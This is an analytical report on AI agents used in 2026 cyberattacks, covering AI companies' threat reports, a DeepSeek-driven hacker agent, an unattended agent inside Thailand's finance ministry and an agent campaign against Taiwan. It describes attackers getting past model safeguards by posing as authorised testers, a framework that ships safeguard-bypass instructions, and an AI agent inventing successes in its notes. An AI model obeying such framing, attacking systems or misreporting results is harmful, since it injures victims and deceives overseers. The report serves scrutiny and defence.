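| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | Looked for unknown flaws in security products and scanned targets around the clock | Built the workflows and joined in some intrusions | Took student data from an education company and citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency, and entered a retailer's live systems |
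| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Probed and attacked web applications without supervision | Set the scope for each target | Took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and model keys from an AI vendor |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | Ran sub-agents that surveyed targets and reviewed code, and helped write an attack on a new flaw | Chose political targets and directed the agents | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

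GTG-50020 also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying to gain access to an unreleased Claude model but failed.

The attributions differ in strength. Anthropic says its evidence on GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft's July 2026 description of the group's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi gives the case some outside support. For GTG-10007, Anthropic refers to "espionage" and to material that matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that the Chinese state ran the operation. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*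 described the operation as a scheme run by two students, although Anthropic had identified only two of several operators.

Anthropic's account of GTG-10007 also seems inconsistent. Anthropic says the group's hands-on work exclusively targeted victims in China, yet it lists citizen records from a Southeast Asian government among the results. An automated workflow may have collected those records, but Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy.

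Human involvement varied widely. Some operators used Claude as an engineering assistant, while others let agents work on several victims at once for hours or days. People generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so a government that looked only for the most autonomous attacks would miss some of the most damaging ones.

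In the same report, Anthropic says that most of the operations used AI to carry out or direct the attack. In the earlier study, only 6.5% of accounts used Claude to move through a network. The findings most likely differ because the study covered every account with enough detail to analyse, while the September report covered only the few cases that Anthropic found most interesting.

### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

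Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. It concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, attribution becomes harder, because investigators have long treated skilled work as a sign of state involvement.

The activist's case is the best evidence for this. One person hacked at least 14 organisations, took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and built a search engine to expose people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic says such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

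The other cases are weaker evidence that AI lets beginners carry out these attacks, because none of the attackers started as beginners. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, GTG-50020 had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms, and at least one member of GTG-10007 had worked in the security industry. AI probably made all of them faster. Anthropic tries to judge how much speed, scale and depth AI added to each operation, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

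Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This has to refer to the general type of attack, because the activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to break into at least four sites. The evidence supports the claim that a capable individual can now do an amount of work that used to take a team, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim. These cases do not settle whether that individual can match a state agency's best work, because a state that ran its best operations on its own models would not appear in Anthropic's logs.

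### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's reports describe much less alarming hacking, partly because the most detailed one is older. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking developer, a group of Korean-language operators and a Chinese-language cluster that had used ChatGPT for malware or phishing. It found no evidence that its models had given any of them new offensive capabilities. Its models had not run the Russian-speaking developer's tools, and OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its platform.

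Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 a month later. The two companies can seem to contradict each other because they assessed different things. OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers anything they could not have found elsewhere, while Anthropic was concerned with how much of the work the AI had done. Claude mostly used known techniques too, so by OpenAI's test it might not have given the attackers anything new.

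OpenAI's later reports have mostly been about scams and propaganda. The February 2026 report covers romance fraud, fake law firms, several influence campaigns, and accounts, probably in China, that asked for information about American officials and federal buildings. OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June. In August, the company banned accounts behind a pro-Russian influence campaign (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) and others that belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation.

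The October 2025 report appears to be OpenAI's latest detailed account of outside hackers using its models to prepare intrusions. Since then, hackers may have chosen other models, or OpenAI may have failed to detect them, or detected them and told only governments and partners. The published record fits all of these explanations, so the lack of later cases does not show that there were no later attacks.

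### Google's two sources

Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its reports on Gemini activity, its own research and incidents that Mandiant investigates for victims. Anthropic and OpenAI lack this last source. Google's reports are also the most regular of the three companies', with issues in February, May, September and November 2026.

Google could see from Gemini activity that a North Korean group, APT45, was sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. Victims' systems would not have contained that evidence. Google can also find signs of AI in attacks that did not involve Gemini. In May 2026 it reported a criminal group's attack on a zero-day and said it had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently invented.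 Google did not think the model was Gemini.

Without the logs, however, Google was inferring AI use from the style of the code. Style can show that a model probably helped, but it is little evidence of how many decisions the model made. Mandiant's cases are also a selective sample because they come from victims who noticed an intrusion and called in investigators, so large organisations are probably overrepresented.

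None of the three companies has full logs for models from other developers, such as xAI or Meta. Meta has released open-weight models, so it could report on only part of their use. xAI can see requests to the models it hosts. If such a company reports no hacking cases, an outsider cannot tell whether it found none, did not look, or found cases but decided not to publish them.

### Missing totals and mixed motives

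The reports cannot be combined to estimate how common AI-enabled hacking is. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned for hacking in total, or how many of its users do similar work legitimately. OpenAI reported on more than 40 "networks" between February 2024 and October 2025, but that number includes scam and propaganda networks. Their units also differ, since a network can contain many accounts, and several of Anthropic's 832 accounts may have belonged to the same group.

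The companies also use different categories. OpenAI sorts hackers' requests by an "LLM ATT&CK Framework", with headings such as "LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting". Anthropic's similarly named "LLM ATT&CK Navigator" uses MITRE's headings, so a figure from one scheme has no direct counterpart in the other.

Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may deliberately use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. This is plausible, although GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 both chose Claude despite the risk of detection. The reports also make the typical attacker look more dangerous than they are, because companies choose notable cases to publish.

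The companies have commercial reasons to publish. As Semafor argued about GTG-1002, a disclosure can also serve as advertising. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short version of its November report, also promotes the company's AI defence service. Other disclosures hurt competitors. In its September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI labs of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers without permission. According to CyberScoop, three US agencies had made a similar accusation against Chinese companies that same week. Later that month, OpenAI linked people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to a distillation campaign, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

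Companies also have reasons to disclose little, since a detailed account of how a model helped criminals could embarrass its developer and help a victim's lawyers. Some of the wording in the reports seems chosen with these risks in mind. Anthropic repeats that thieves took keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems, and that it found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI stresses that its models refused openly malicious requests. These statements may all be accurate, but they are also what each company would most want readers to remember.

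The companies explain little about what they leave out. Guru and colleagues anonymised the 832 accounts so that readers could not identify the users, and OpenAI blacked out personal details in documents that scammers had uploaded. Each company probably also leaves details out to protect victims who want to stay anonymous and to avoid teaching attackers how it detects them. Anthropic has shared more technical indicators since the GTG-1002 case, and its September report includes network addresses and other traces for several groups. These privacy and security concerns don't explain why Anthropic left out a monthly count of accounts banned for hacking, since a count would identify nobody and teach attackers very little.

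## A lone hacker in China who ran DeepSeek as an attack agent

Most of the threat reports describe attackers who used models from American companies, but a hacker known online as "knaithe" and "KnYuan" mainly used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The case became public without DeepSeek's help, because the hacker's AI agent accidentally put the operation's files on the open internet, where Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found them. Unit 42's report of 30 July 2026 describes an agent that searched for victims by itself but failed to break into any of them.

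Unit 42 places the hacker in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, and cites activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as evidence. The hacker maintained a program there called 1DayNews, which collects announcements of new security flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over the messaging app Telegram. Security staff could use the program to decide which flaws to fix first. Unit 42's researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that they believed the hacker was independent and had no link to a state.

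### The set-up

The hacker sent orders over Telegram to Hermes, the agent framework. Hermes gave a DeepSeek model access to a terminal, and the model chose targets, assessed flaws and wrote code. The hacker had given the agent instructions for using FOFA, a Chinese search engine for systems connected to the internet. Hermes also comes with instructions meant to get a model to bypass its safeguards. Unit 42 does not report whether the DeepSeek model's safeguards had to be bypassed.

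DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so the hacker could have self-hosted one. Instead, Hermes sent its requests directly to DeepSeek's service. The company therefore received all of these requests and could have logged them.

The hacker took more trouble to hide from American companies. The hacker sent requests to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a third-party proxy service and changed settings in both tools to leave fewer traces. Claude Code's history contained only ten entries: connection tests, model checks and an installation request. The hacker also tried a Chinese tool, Qwen Code, in two sessions and connected it to four families of Chinese models. Unit 42 thinks the hacker was comparing products.

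### The session of 7 May 2026

Unit 42 reconstructed a single Hermes session from the agent's logs. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reproduces a diagram of the session that bears the date 5 May, two days earlier than the date in Unit 42's text. The investigators found one order at the start and say they were "unable to recover" any further instructions, so the hacker may have sent others that the files did not preserve.

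The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code for a known flaw, found 84 Langflow systems through FOFA and scanned them. One ran a vulnerable version, but the attack also required automatic login or a public workflow, and this system had neither. The agent estimated the number of exploitable systems at "probably 0" and decided to look for a flaw that affected more systems.

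As far as the logs show, nobody told the agent to give up on Langflow or what to try next. It checked how widely ten families of products were used, then searched GitHub for recent attack code and sorted the results by number of stars. It settled on n8n, a tool for automating routine office work. The n8n attack had 258 stars and the maximum severity score of 10, and the agent wrote that it looked "extremely promising". FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

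The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and probed roughly 40 addresses, most of which did not respond. Three systems ran vulnerable versions. One had three web forms of the kind the attack needed, but all three required a login. The agent looked at the attack code again only after this, and found that it worked only on forms open to anyone. It scanned more than 50 more systems without finding such a form, and the recovered log ends there.

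The agent's change of target is better evidence of autonomy than the request speeds Anthropic cited in the GTG-1002 case, because a fixed script would not have recognized Langflow as a dead end and looked for another target. But the agent's judgement was poor. It treated GitHub stars as a sign that attackers were using the code, and it picked n8n before checking what the attack required.

Unit 42 draws larger conclusions than the session supports. It describes an "end-to-end" autonomous capability, but the agent never got past the breach stage, so the session doesn't show how it would have performed inside a network. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, but a person checking 40 addresses would have used a scanner too, and would have needed far less time than that.

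Its claim that the attacks narrowly failed is more reasonable. The agent had working attack code and had found outdated systems, and it might have broken in if it had found a single n8n system with an open form. But it had checked dozens of systems without finding one.

### What the hacker did by hand

The hacker also attacked other systems with ordinary scanners and scripts, and these attacks went better. The table compares them with the agent's.

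| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | One vulnerable system found, no break-in |
| n8n | Agent | Three vulnerable systems found, no break-in |
| Citrix NetScaler, for remote access | Hacker | Data taken from three organisations |
| Marimo, a programming notebook | Hacker | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat, for running web applications | Hacker | Attempts on nine servers, no confirmed success |
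| A Windows VPN service | Hacker | Attempts on three systems, no confirmed success |

The stolen data consisted of fragments of the NetScaler devices' memory. The hacker searched them for login cookies, probably to take over the sessions of logged-in users. One target was a government body in Malaysia, which the hacker attacked over several days and later returned to through a proxy. Andy Piazza, who leads Unit 42's threat research, played down the results in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, saying, "Overall, they weren't very successful."

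Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous attacks. The real number is probably higher, because the hacker deleted a list of further targets before the investigators arrived.

Every confirmed success came from an attack that a person ran, but those manual attacks may also have involved AI. The hacker had given Codex full access to the folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it cannot tell whether Codex helped. The hacker and the agent also attacked different products, so comparing their results is a poor test of human skill against the model's.

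The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, carries an AI-generated summary of the case titled *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). According to the summary, the "AI-driven attacks" enabled the theft of data. An official who relied on it would wrongly credit the agent with the hacker's success.

### How the agent exposed the operation

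In response to a Telegram command, Hermes started a small file-sharing web server in the hacker's home directory, where all the operation's files were stored, instead of in a separate folder. Anyone who found the address could read the attack scripts, target lists, access keys, command history and the agent's session logs.

Unit 42 is confident that the hacker did not mean to expose the folder, since the same person had emptied attack folders after use and turned off the storage of Codex's responses. It does not quote the Telegram command, so outsiders cannot judge how far the agent was responsible for the mistake. People also leave folders open without AI, but this one contained the agent's running explanation of why each target looked promising, which an ordinary hacker's folder would be unlikely to include.

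The public learned of the session about twelve weeks after it happened. Unit 42 does not say when it found the files. It shared its findings with OpenAI and with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies exchange information, but its report does not mention a warning to Malaysia or any other government.

### What the AI companies could see

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, but before Unit 42 contacted the company, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was linked to the campaign. The storage setting the hacker had changed in Codex did not affect OpenAI's records.

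OpenAI does not appear to have published its own report of the ban, so its threat reports probably leave out at least one hacking case it detected. It is unclear whether OpenAI connected the banned account to a wider campaign before hearing from Unit 42, or whether it told any government.

Anthropic had less to notice, if the recovered history is complete. A connection test is not suspicious, and the proxy would have made it harder to trace to the hacker. Unit 42 suggests that the safeguards on Western models led the hacker to use DeepSeek. The refusals by OpenAI's model support this, but the Claude Code history contains no attack requests for Claude to refuse.

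DeepSeek was in the best position to see the attack, because its servers handled the agent's requests as the agent abandoned Langflow, chose n8n and looked for victims. The systems the agent probed in the n8n attack were in China, but nothing public shows whether DeepSeek noticed, closed an account or told the Chinese authorities.

### An unattended agent in Thailand's Ministry of Finance

Earlier that July, researchers had found another exposed workspace with Hermes logs, from an agent that was already inside its target's network. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes three open folders on a server in Hong Kong. Hunt.io is a company that looks for attackers' servers, and Bob Diachenko is a security researcher and journalist. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, they recovered 585 files, including attack code, stolen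 passwords and records of the agent's work.

The operator ran Hermes in "YOLO" mode, which lets it execute dangerous commands without asking for approval. Five log files show that the agent looked for ways to gain administrator rights on a ministry machine, listed programs and files, and, apparently on the operator's instructions, searched a web folder belonging to the office of the ministry's most senior official. The folder contained evaluation forms and personnel records dating back to 2012.

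Hunt.io and Diachenko conclude that the operator compromised several ministry systems. They found a hidden page for running commands on one of the ministry's web servers, and the Hong Kong server held custom malware called Hades, designed to keep access to a machine after a break-in. They found no evidence that data had left the network, and they could not determine how the operator first got in. Some of the other files are weaker evidence. For example, session cookies from a ministry administration panel show that the operator reached the panel, but not that the operator logged in, because the panel issues cookies to every visitor.

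The researchers describe the attack as "largely driven by Hermes", but five logs of exploration are weak evidence for that claim. The operator also had many scripts written specifically for the ministry's systems, and the researchers do not establish whether a person or a model wrote them. They also do not name the model that Hermes was using, so an outsider cannot tell which company, if any, holds logs of the intrusion.

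The attribution is weak. The researchers have "low-to-medium confidence" that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well, and they name no group or state. Their evidence includes a Chinese word in a password, an access key for FOFA, and the server's location in Hong Kong. They also cite the server's earlier use to control ShadowPad malware, even though they say elsewhere that a certificate from that period is unrelated to this attack. Someone else may have been renting the server during that earlier period.

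Hunt.io told Thailand's national response team and its National Cyber Security Agency on 15 July, and they acknowledged the warning the same day. The earliest trace of the operation dates from 26 June, so the attackers had been active for at least 19 days. Hunt.io waited the customary seven days before publishing. The Thai agencies may have known something already, but neither they nor the finance ministry has said so. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry did not respond to questions and had not acknowledged the intrusion. Soon after the report, Thai officials announced plans to strengthen defences against AI agents but did not mention the case.

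### Exposed workspaces as a source of evidence

Several other cases came to light the same way. The security company Trend Micro read one attacker's conversations with an AI agent, which were stored on a badly configured server, and learned that six Mexican government bodies had been broken into within nine days. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server with logs of more than 900 successful attacks. The operator had used Claude Code and OpenClaw in those attacks.

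An exposed workspace can show which model an attacker used, which is often impossible to tell from the victim's side. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, could not always identify the model that Chinese state-affiliated hackers were using. A workspace can also show that an attacker combined models from different companies. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Hunt.io had earlier found 13 servers whose files showed hackers using both Claude Code and DeepSeek.

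These files also record failed attacks. The owners of the n8n systems that knaithe's agent probed probably noticed nothing unusual, and nobody can estimate how often agents succeed without a record of their failures.

Workspaces are less helpful for identifying the attacker. In October 2026 the security company VULONE examined an exposed server from which one operator had run 66 AI-driven operations. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* concludes that the best way to identify the operator is through the billing and identity records that AI providers hold for the operator's accounts. The same may be true of knaithe, since DeepSeek could probably match the hacker's access key to an account, but Unit 42 could not.

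The files can also be misleading. Operators delete some of them, as knaithe did, and could plant others. An agent's notes may contain invented successes, as Claude's did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

No one can work out how common autonomous attacks are from the workspaces that researchers happen to find. Piazza told IT Brew that most AI attacks his team sees "are not very successful", and knaithe's agent fits that description. But VULONE reports that 48 of the 66 operations it examined gained some level of access, so a careless operator can still be effective. Both accounts miss operators who protect their files, and those operators may include the most capable.

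There may also be a bias towards attacks that use agents, because Hermes saves its results in folders with a standard name that is easy to search for. Hunt.io searched open directories for that name and got 575 results. These were individual files rather than attackers, and the Thai case alone accounted for five log files. Hermes also has many legitimate users, so some of the files may be unrelated to hacking.

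Governments could run such searches themselves. The server that VULONE examined had been open for about two weeks and had received more than 753,000 requests from 19,307 addresses, but VULONE learned of it only through a tip from another researcher. Hunt.io has also published the folder name it searches for, so an operator who reads the report can change the name or put a password on the server.

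## AI agents against Taiwan's government

Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, reported on 12 August 2026 that a team of AI agents had broken into an Asian government's systems in the first four days of July. Dream had found the agents' working files, as Unit 42 had found knaithe's. It did not name the government, but the Financial Times, which it had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said its monitors had detected an attack involving AI agents in July. Thailand's government had made no such statement about its finance ministry, so the Taiwanese case offers a rare chance to compare a researcher's account with a government's.

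### Four days in July

The files totaled 160 megabytes. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream discovered the operation through them. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that Dream was already investigating the campaign when it found them. If SecureWorld's account is right, Dream must have had some earlier sign of the attack, perhaps from a victim.

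The campaign ran from 1 to 4 July and started from a single government portal, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a summary by Tenable, another security company. The agents attacked in 12 waves, mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, a Reuters report (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), traces the records to the justice ministry. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Dream's post, adds that the agents took details of internal infrastructure and set up persistent access, a way back in after the first break-in.

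Mapping a system means finding out what it is and what it connects to. An agent can often do that without entering the system, so the 21 mapped systems are not 21 break-ins. The accounts and records are better measures of what the attackers achieved.

The agents then moved on to the government's IT suppliers, a government email system, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying the agents were "scanning them all in parallel" for configuration mistakes and other weaknesses. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the campaign "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies, which sounds like a break-in, but Dream's quoted findings describe only a scan.

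The agents got in through ordinary weaknesses. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said in TechRadar's *World first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* that the attackers "invented nothing new to run it with". He attributed every confirmed way in to familiar failures in login checks and in APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, and also mentioned development systems that anyone could reach from the internet. Taiwan's ministry likewise said that the attackers had used backup and test systems as stepping stones. The two sides' accounts agree on this point, one of the few on which they can be checked against each other.

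### How the agents divided the work

The operator built the attack system on two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Knaithe had also used Hermes. The sub-agents, each with its own target or technique, were labeled A to Q, which makes 17 if no letter was skipped. As many as eight worked at the same time. 東森美洲電視's *傳中國駭客殺進台灣 首見「 AI全程自主網攻」入侵政府系統* (2026), a Chinese-language television station's summary of the Financial Times report, lists their jobs as searching for targets, researching possible flaws and trying different routes in. Splitting the work saved time. It may also have kept each agent's task short enough to avoid the old problem of models losing track of a long operation.

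*Exploring ChatGPT* describes one agent checking whether another had found anything. GTG-1002's operators had to do such checks themselves. But an agent can repeat the mistake of the agent it is checking, especially if both run on the same model, so the files alone are weaker proof of a break-in than confirmation from the victim.

When a route failed, the system reassessed what it had learned and sent other agents to look for alternatives. Dream calls part of this "Bayesian prioritization". A Bayesian method starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an attacker estimates a 30% chance that a route is open, then runs a test that detects 80% of open routes and never reports a closed route as open. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%, and another route may now look better. Dream's label does not show whether the agents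 did such calculations or had a model write down plausible-looking percentages.

In research phases called "Learning Cycles", an agent also searched vulnerability databases, GitHub and security publications for techniques that suited the systems it was attacking. Knaithe's agent had also searched GitHub after its first plan failed, but it picked its next attack largely by popularity and had no success. The agents used against Taiwan seem to have matched techniques to targets much better, but Dream had only the records of a campaign that worked, and the same operator may have failed elsewhere.

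### How much people did

Dream's post calls the attack "near-autonomous" and describes a framework that could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention". Much of the press went further. SecureWorld put "fully autonomous" in its headline, and Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, described what looked like the first "fully autonomous, end-to-end" operation against a government. Dream's own chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, told the Financial Times that he had never seen such a fully autonomous attack, according to 東森美洲電視.

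Taiwan's ministry gave a more modest description. The most detailed report of its statement is 謝 (2026), *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The ministry described a hybrid attack, in which hackers combined their own operations with help from agents such as OpenClaw. It said the agents could quickly chain several techniques together, which made the attack fast, cheap and large in scale.

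These descriptions rest on different evidence. Dream had the attackers' files, the ministry had its monitoring and its investigation of the affected agencies, and most journalists had only what Dream told them. Dream declined Reuters' request for its data, and the ministry's statement included no logs, so outsiders cannot check how either reached its conclusion.

Both could be right. Dream's files would show what the agents did, but could easily omit work that a person did by hand from another machine. The ministry might have seen traces of that work on the victims' systems. It might also have only assumed a person was involved, since an agent and a person can leave similar traces.

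Dream wrote that a system like this takes more than "just" running a model, because somebody has to adapt it to the task, coordinate the agents and tune how they make decisions. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that "there's still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. That is a fair objection to "fully autonomous", but the agents could still have done everything after that alone.

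How often the operator stepped in during the four days matters more. Tenable mentions messages from the operator in the files, so a person was giving the agents some instructions. If the operator used those messages only to start the waves, the case belongs with exploit_agent on the scale of autonomy, but it is closer to GTG-1002 if the operator approved each break-in. Dream could probably settle this by publishing the number and timing of the messages. Until it does, "near-autonomous" is the best-supported label for the work within each wave, but there is less evidence for applying it to the whole campaign.

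### What the ministry knew before 12 August

The ministry says it detected the attack before the public heard of it, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from the ministry, which made its statement a day after Dream's post.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–4 July | The agents attack in 12 waves |
| July, day not given | Government monitors notice an "abnormal attack" |
| 20 July | The National Institute of Cyber Security begins sending alerts |
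| 12 August | Dream and the Financial Times publish |
| 13 August | The ministry makes its statement |

The first alerts went out 16 days after the last wave. The monitors may have noticed the attack while it was going on, some time afterwards, or only shortly before the alerts. If the agents had set up persistent access, the attackers could have used it during those 16 days. The ministry said on 13 August that the affected agencies had dealt with the incident and that it would keep looking for other routes the attackers might have used.

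謝 (2026) reports in *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩* that government bodies and certain other organisations covered by Taiwan's cybersecurity law must report an incident within one hour. This rule should help the government notice such attacks early, but an agency can only report an intrusion it has noticed. The ministry has not said whether the first warning came from an agency, from its own monitors' data or from someone outside the government. It is also unclear whether Dream contacted Taiwan before publishing.

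It is harder to establish when the ministry learned that AI was involved. The alerts of 20 July may have warned of agents, or only of an unusual intrusion. The best official evidence is a monthly security bulletin, 數位發展部's *資通安全網路月報* (2026), which says the ministry found hackers using OpenClaw and Hermes against government websites that month. The bulletin confirms that they broke into a cloud service and caused a data leak, and that they exploited existing weaknesses in individual sites. It also names both frameworks that Dream identified, while reports of the ministry's statement on 13 August name only OpenClaw.

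The bulletin covers July but has no publication date. It mentions guidance that the ministry released on 31 July, so the ministry finished the bulletin on that day at the earliest. If it came out before 12 August, it would be good evidence that Taiwan had identified the agents by itself. If it came out later, the ministry could have taken the name Hermes from Dream. The wording suggests but does not prove a discovery in July.

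Other official records do not settle the matter. Minutes of a ministry meeting on 18 August, 數位發展部 (2026), mention that a national cybersecurity council discussed threats from the most advanced AI models on 9 July, five days after the campaign ended. The minutes do not mention the attack, but they omit the meeting's discussion items, so officials may have talked about it there. The council may have put AI on its agenda because of general alarm over new models such as Mythos.

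The ministry most likely knew of a serious intrusion by 20 July and may well have known about the agents by the end of the month. There is no public sign that it knew of the 85 accounts or the 2,564 records before Dream did. Its statement does not appear to confirm either figure, so the ministry may have found less than Dream, found more, or examined a somewhat different set of intrusions.

The government's ordinary statistics would not have raised an alarm, so someone had to examine the attack itself to learn that it was unusual. According to the July bulletin, government bodies filed 145 incident reports that month, 38% fewer than in July 2025, and 62 of the 145 came from drills. The number of threat reports shared by agencies' monitoring systems also fell about 18% from the month before, to 73,650. Twelve waves of agents could go unnoticed in these totals, because one intrusion into many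 connected systems may produce only a few reports.

Without Dream, the public might have learned very little about the attack. The ministry made its statement 24 days after the first alerts, after a newspaper had named Taiwan. The bulletin might still have disclosed the attack eventually, but it covers the case in only one sentence, in a paragraph of incident statistics.

Officials have since blamed AI for other attacks, with less supporting detail. On 12 November Chou Chih-ho, deputy head of Taiwan's cybersecurity agency, said that hackers helped by AI had recently attacked more than ten companies and leaked about 8 million personal records. 謝's report of his remarks does not describe what the AI did in any of those attacks or connect them to the July campaign.

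### Why researchers suspect China

Dream did not attribute the attack to a group or a state. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* opens by describing a "Chinese-language operator", which is safer than the headline's "China-Linked Hacker". Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports the main clue, that the attackers' internal communications were in simplified Chinese. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan uses traditional ones, and Tenable notes that the stolen data was in traditional Chinese.

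The contrast makes a Taiwanese operator less likely, but many people in Singapore and Malaysia also write simplified Chinese, and an impostor could easily have used a model to translate the instructions. Even if the operator lived in mainland China, that would not prove the state was behind the operation. Unit 42 believed that Knaithe, a hacker who lived there, was independent.

The choice of targets also points towards China, which claims Taiwan as its territory and has an interest in its government and energy supply. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, a figure that presumably includes many automated probes. This record of attacks makes China a reasonable first suspect for any attack on Taiwan, but it is not evidence of who carried out this one.

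The ministry said it had fully investigated the source of the attack, but disclosed only that the attack had "overseas" characteristics. It did not explain why it named no country. It may have used "source" to mean the network addresses the attack came from, which often belong to rented or hijacked machines and do not identify the person using them. Fear of offending Beijing is a less convincing explanation, since another part of Taiwan's government had openly blamed China for millions of attacks that January. The ministry may also have had better evidence that it wanted to keep secret, or have left the accusation to the intelligence services.

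China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the attack, and it does not appear to have commented since.

### The unnamed model

None of the published accounts names the language model the agents used. CyberScoop says the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks. Either can work with a self-hosted or commercial model, and an operator can give different agents different models.

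According to Dream, the attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as authorised security testing, as GTG-1002 had done with Claude. This shows that the model had safeguards, but many open-weight models have them too, so it does little to identify which model the attackers used.

Taiwan's investigators had little chance of identifying the model from the victims' systems. Dream had a better chance because it had the workspace, but either the files did not contain the model's name or Dream chose not to publish it.

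If the operator used a commercial service, Taiwan's government could ask the provider for its logs, but it would first have to know which company to ask.

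## Criminal groups and attackers nobody has named

China was the obvious suspect in the attack on Taiwan, though researchers could not prove it was responsible. For many other attacks with AI agents, they can only guess at the attacker's motive or language. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one of the most advanced examples, exploit_agent, on 16 November 2026.

### exploit_agent and its unknown owner

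The system exploits the delay between the release of a security update and its installation. Once a software maker publishes an update, anyone can compare the old code with the new, often find the flaw in the changed lines, and attack organisations that have not installed the update. Skilled people have long made these comparisons by hand. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, exploit_agent automated both the comparison and the attack for popular web applications.

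Google found the system on a staging server, where attackers prepare their tools and store what they steal. The owner had left it open to the internet, much as knaithe's agent had done with the hacker's home directory. The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing webshells, which are small hidden programs for controlling a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells that other attackers had planted. The attacker presumably expected to find rivals on the same machines, which suggests that the victims were easy targets that many attackers find by scanning.

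Google inferred from traces of activity on the server that its owner was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The traces don't show whether the owner wanted French victims in particular or was attacking an application that happens to be popular in France.

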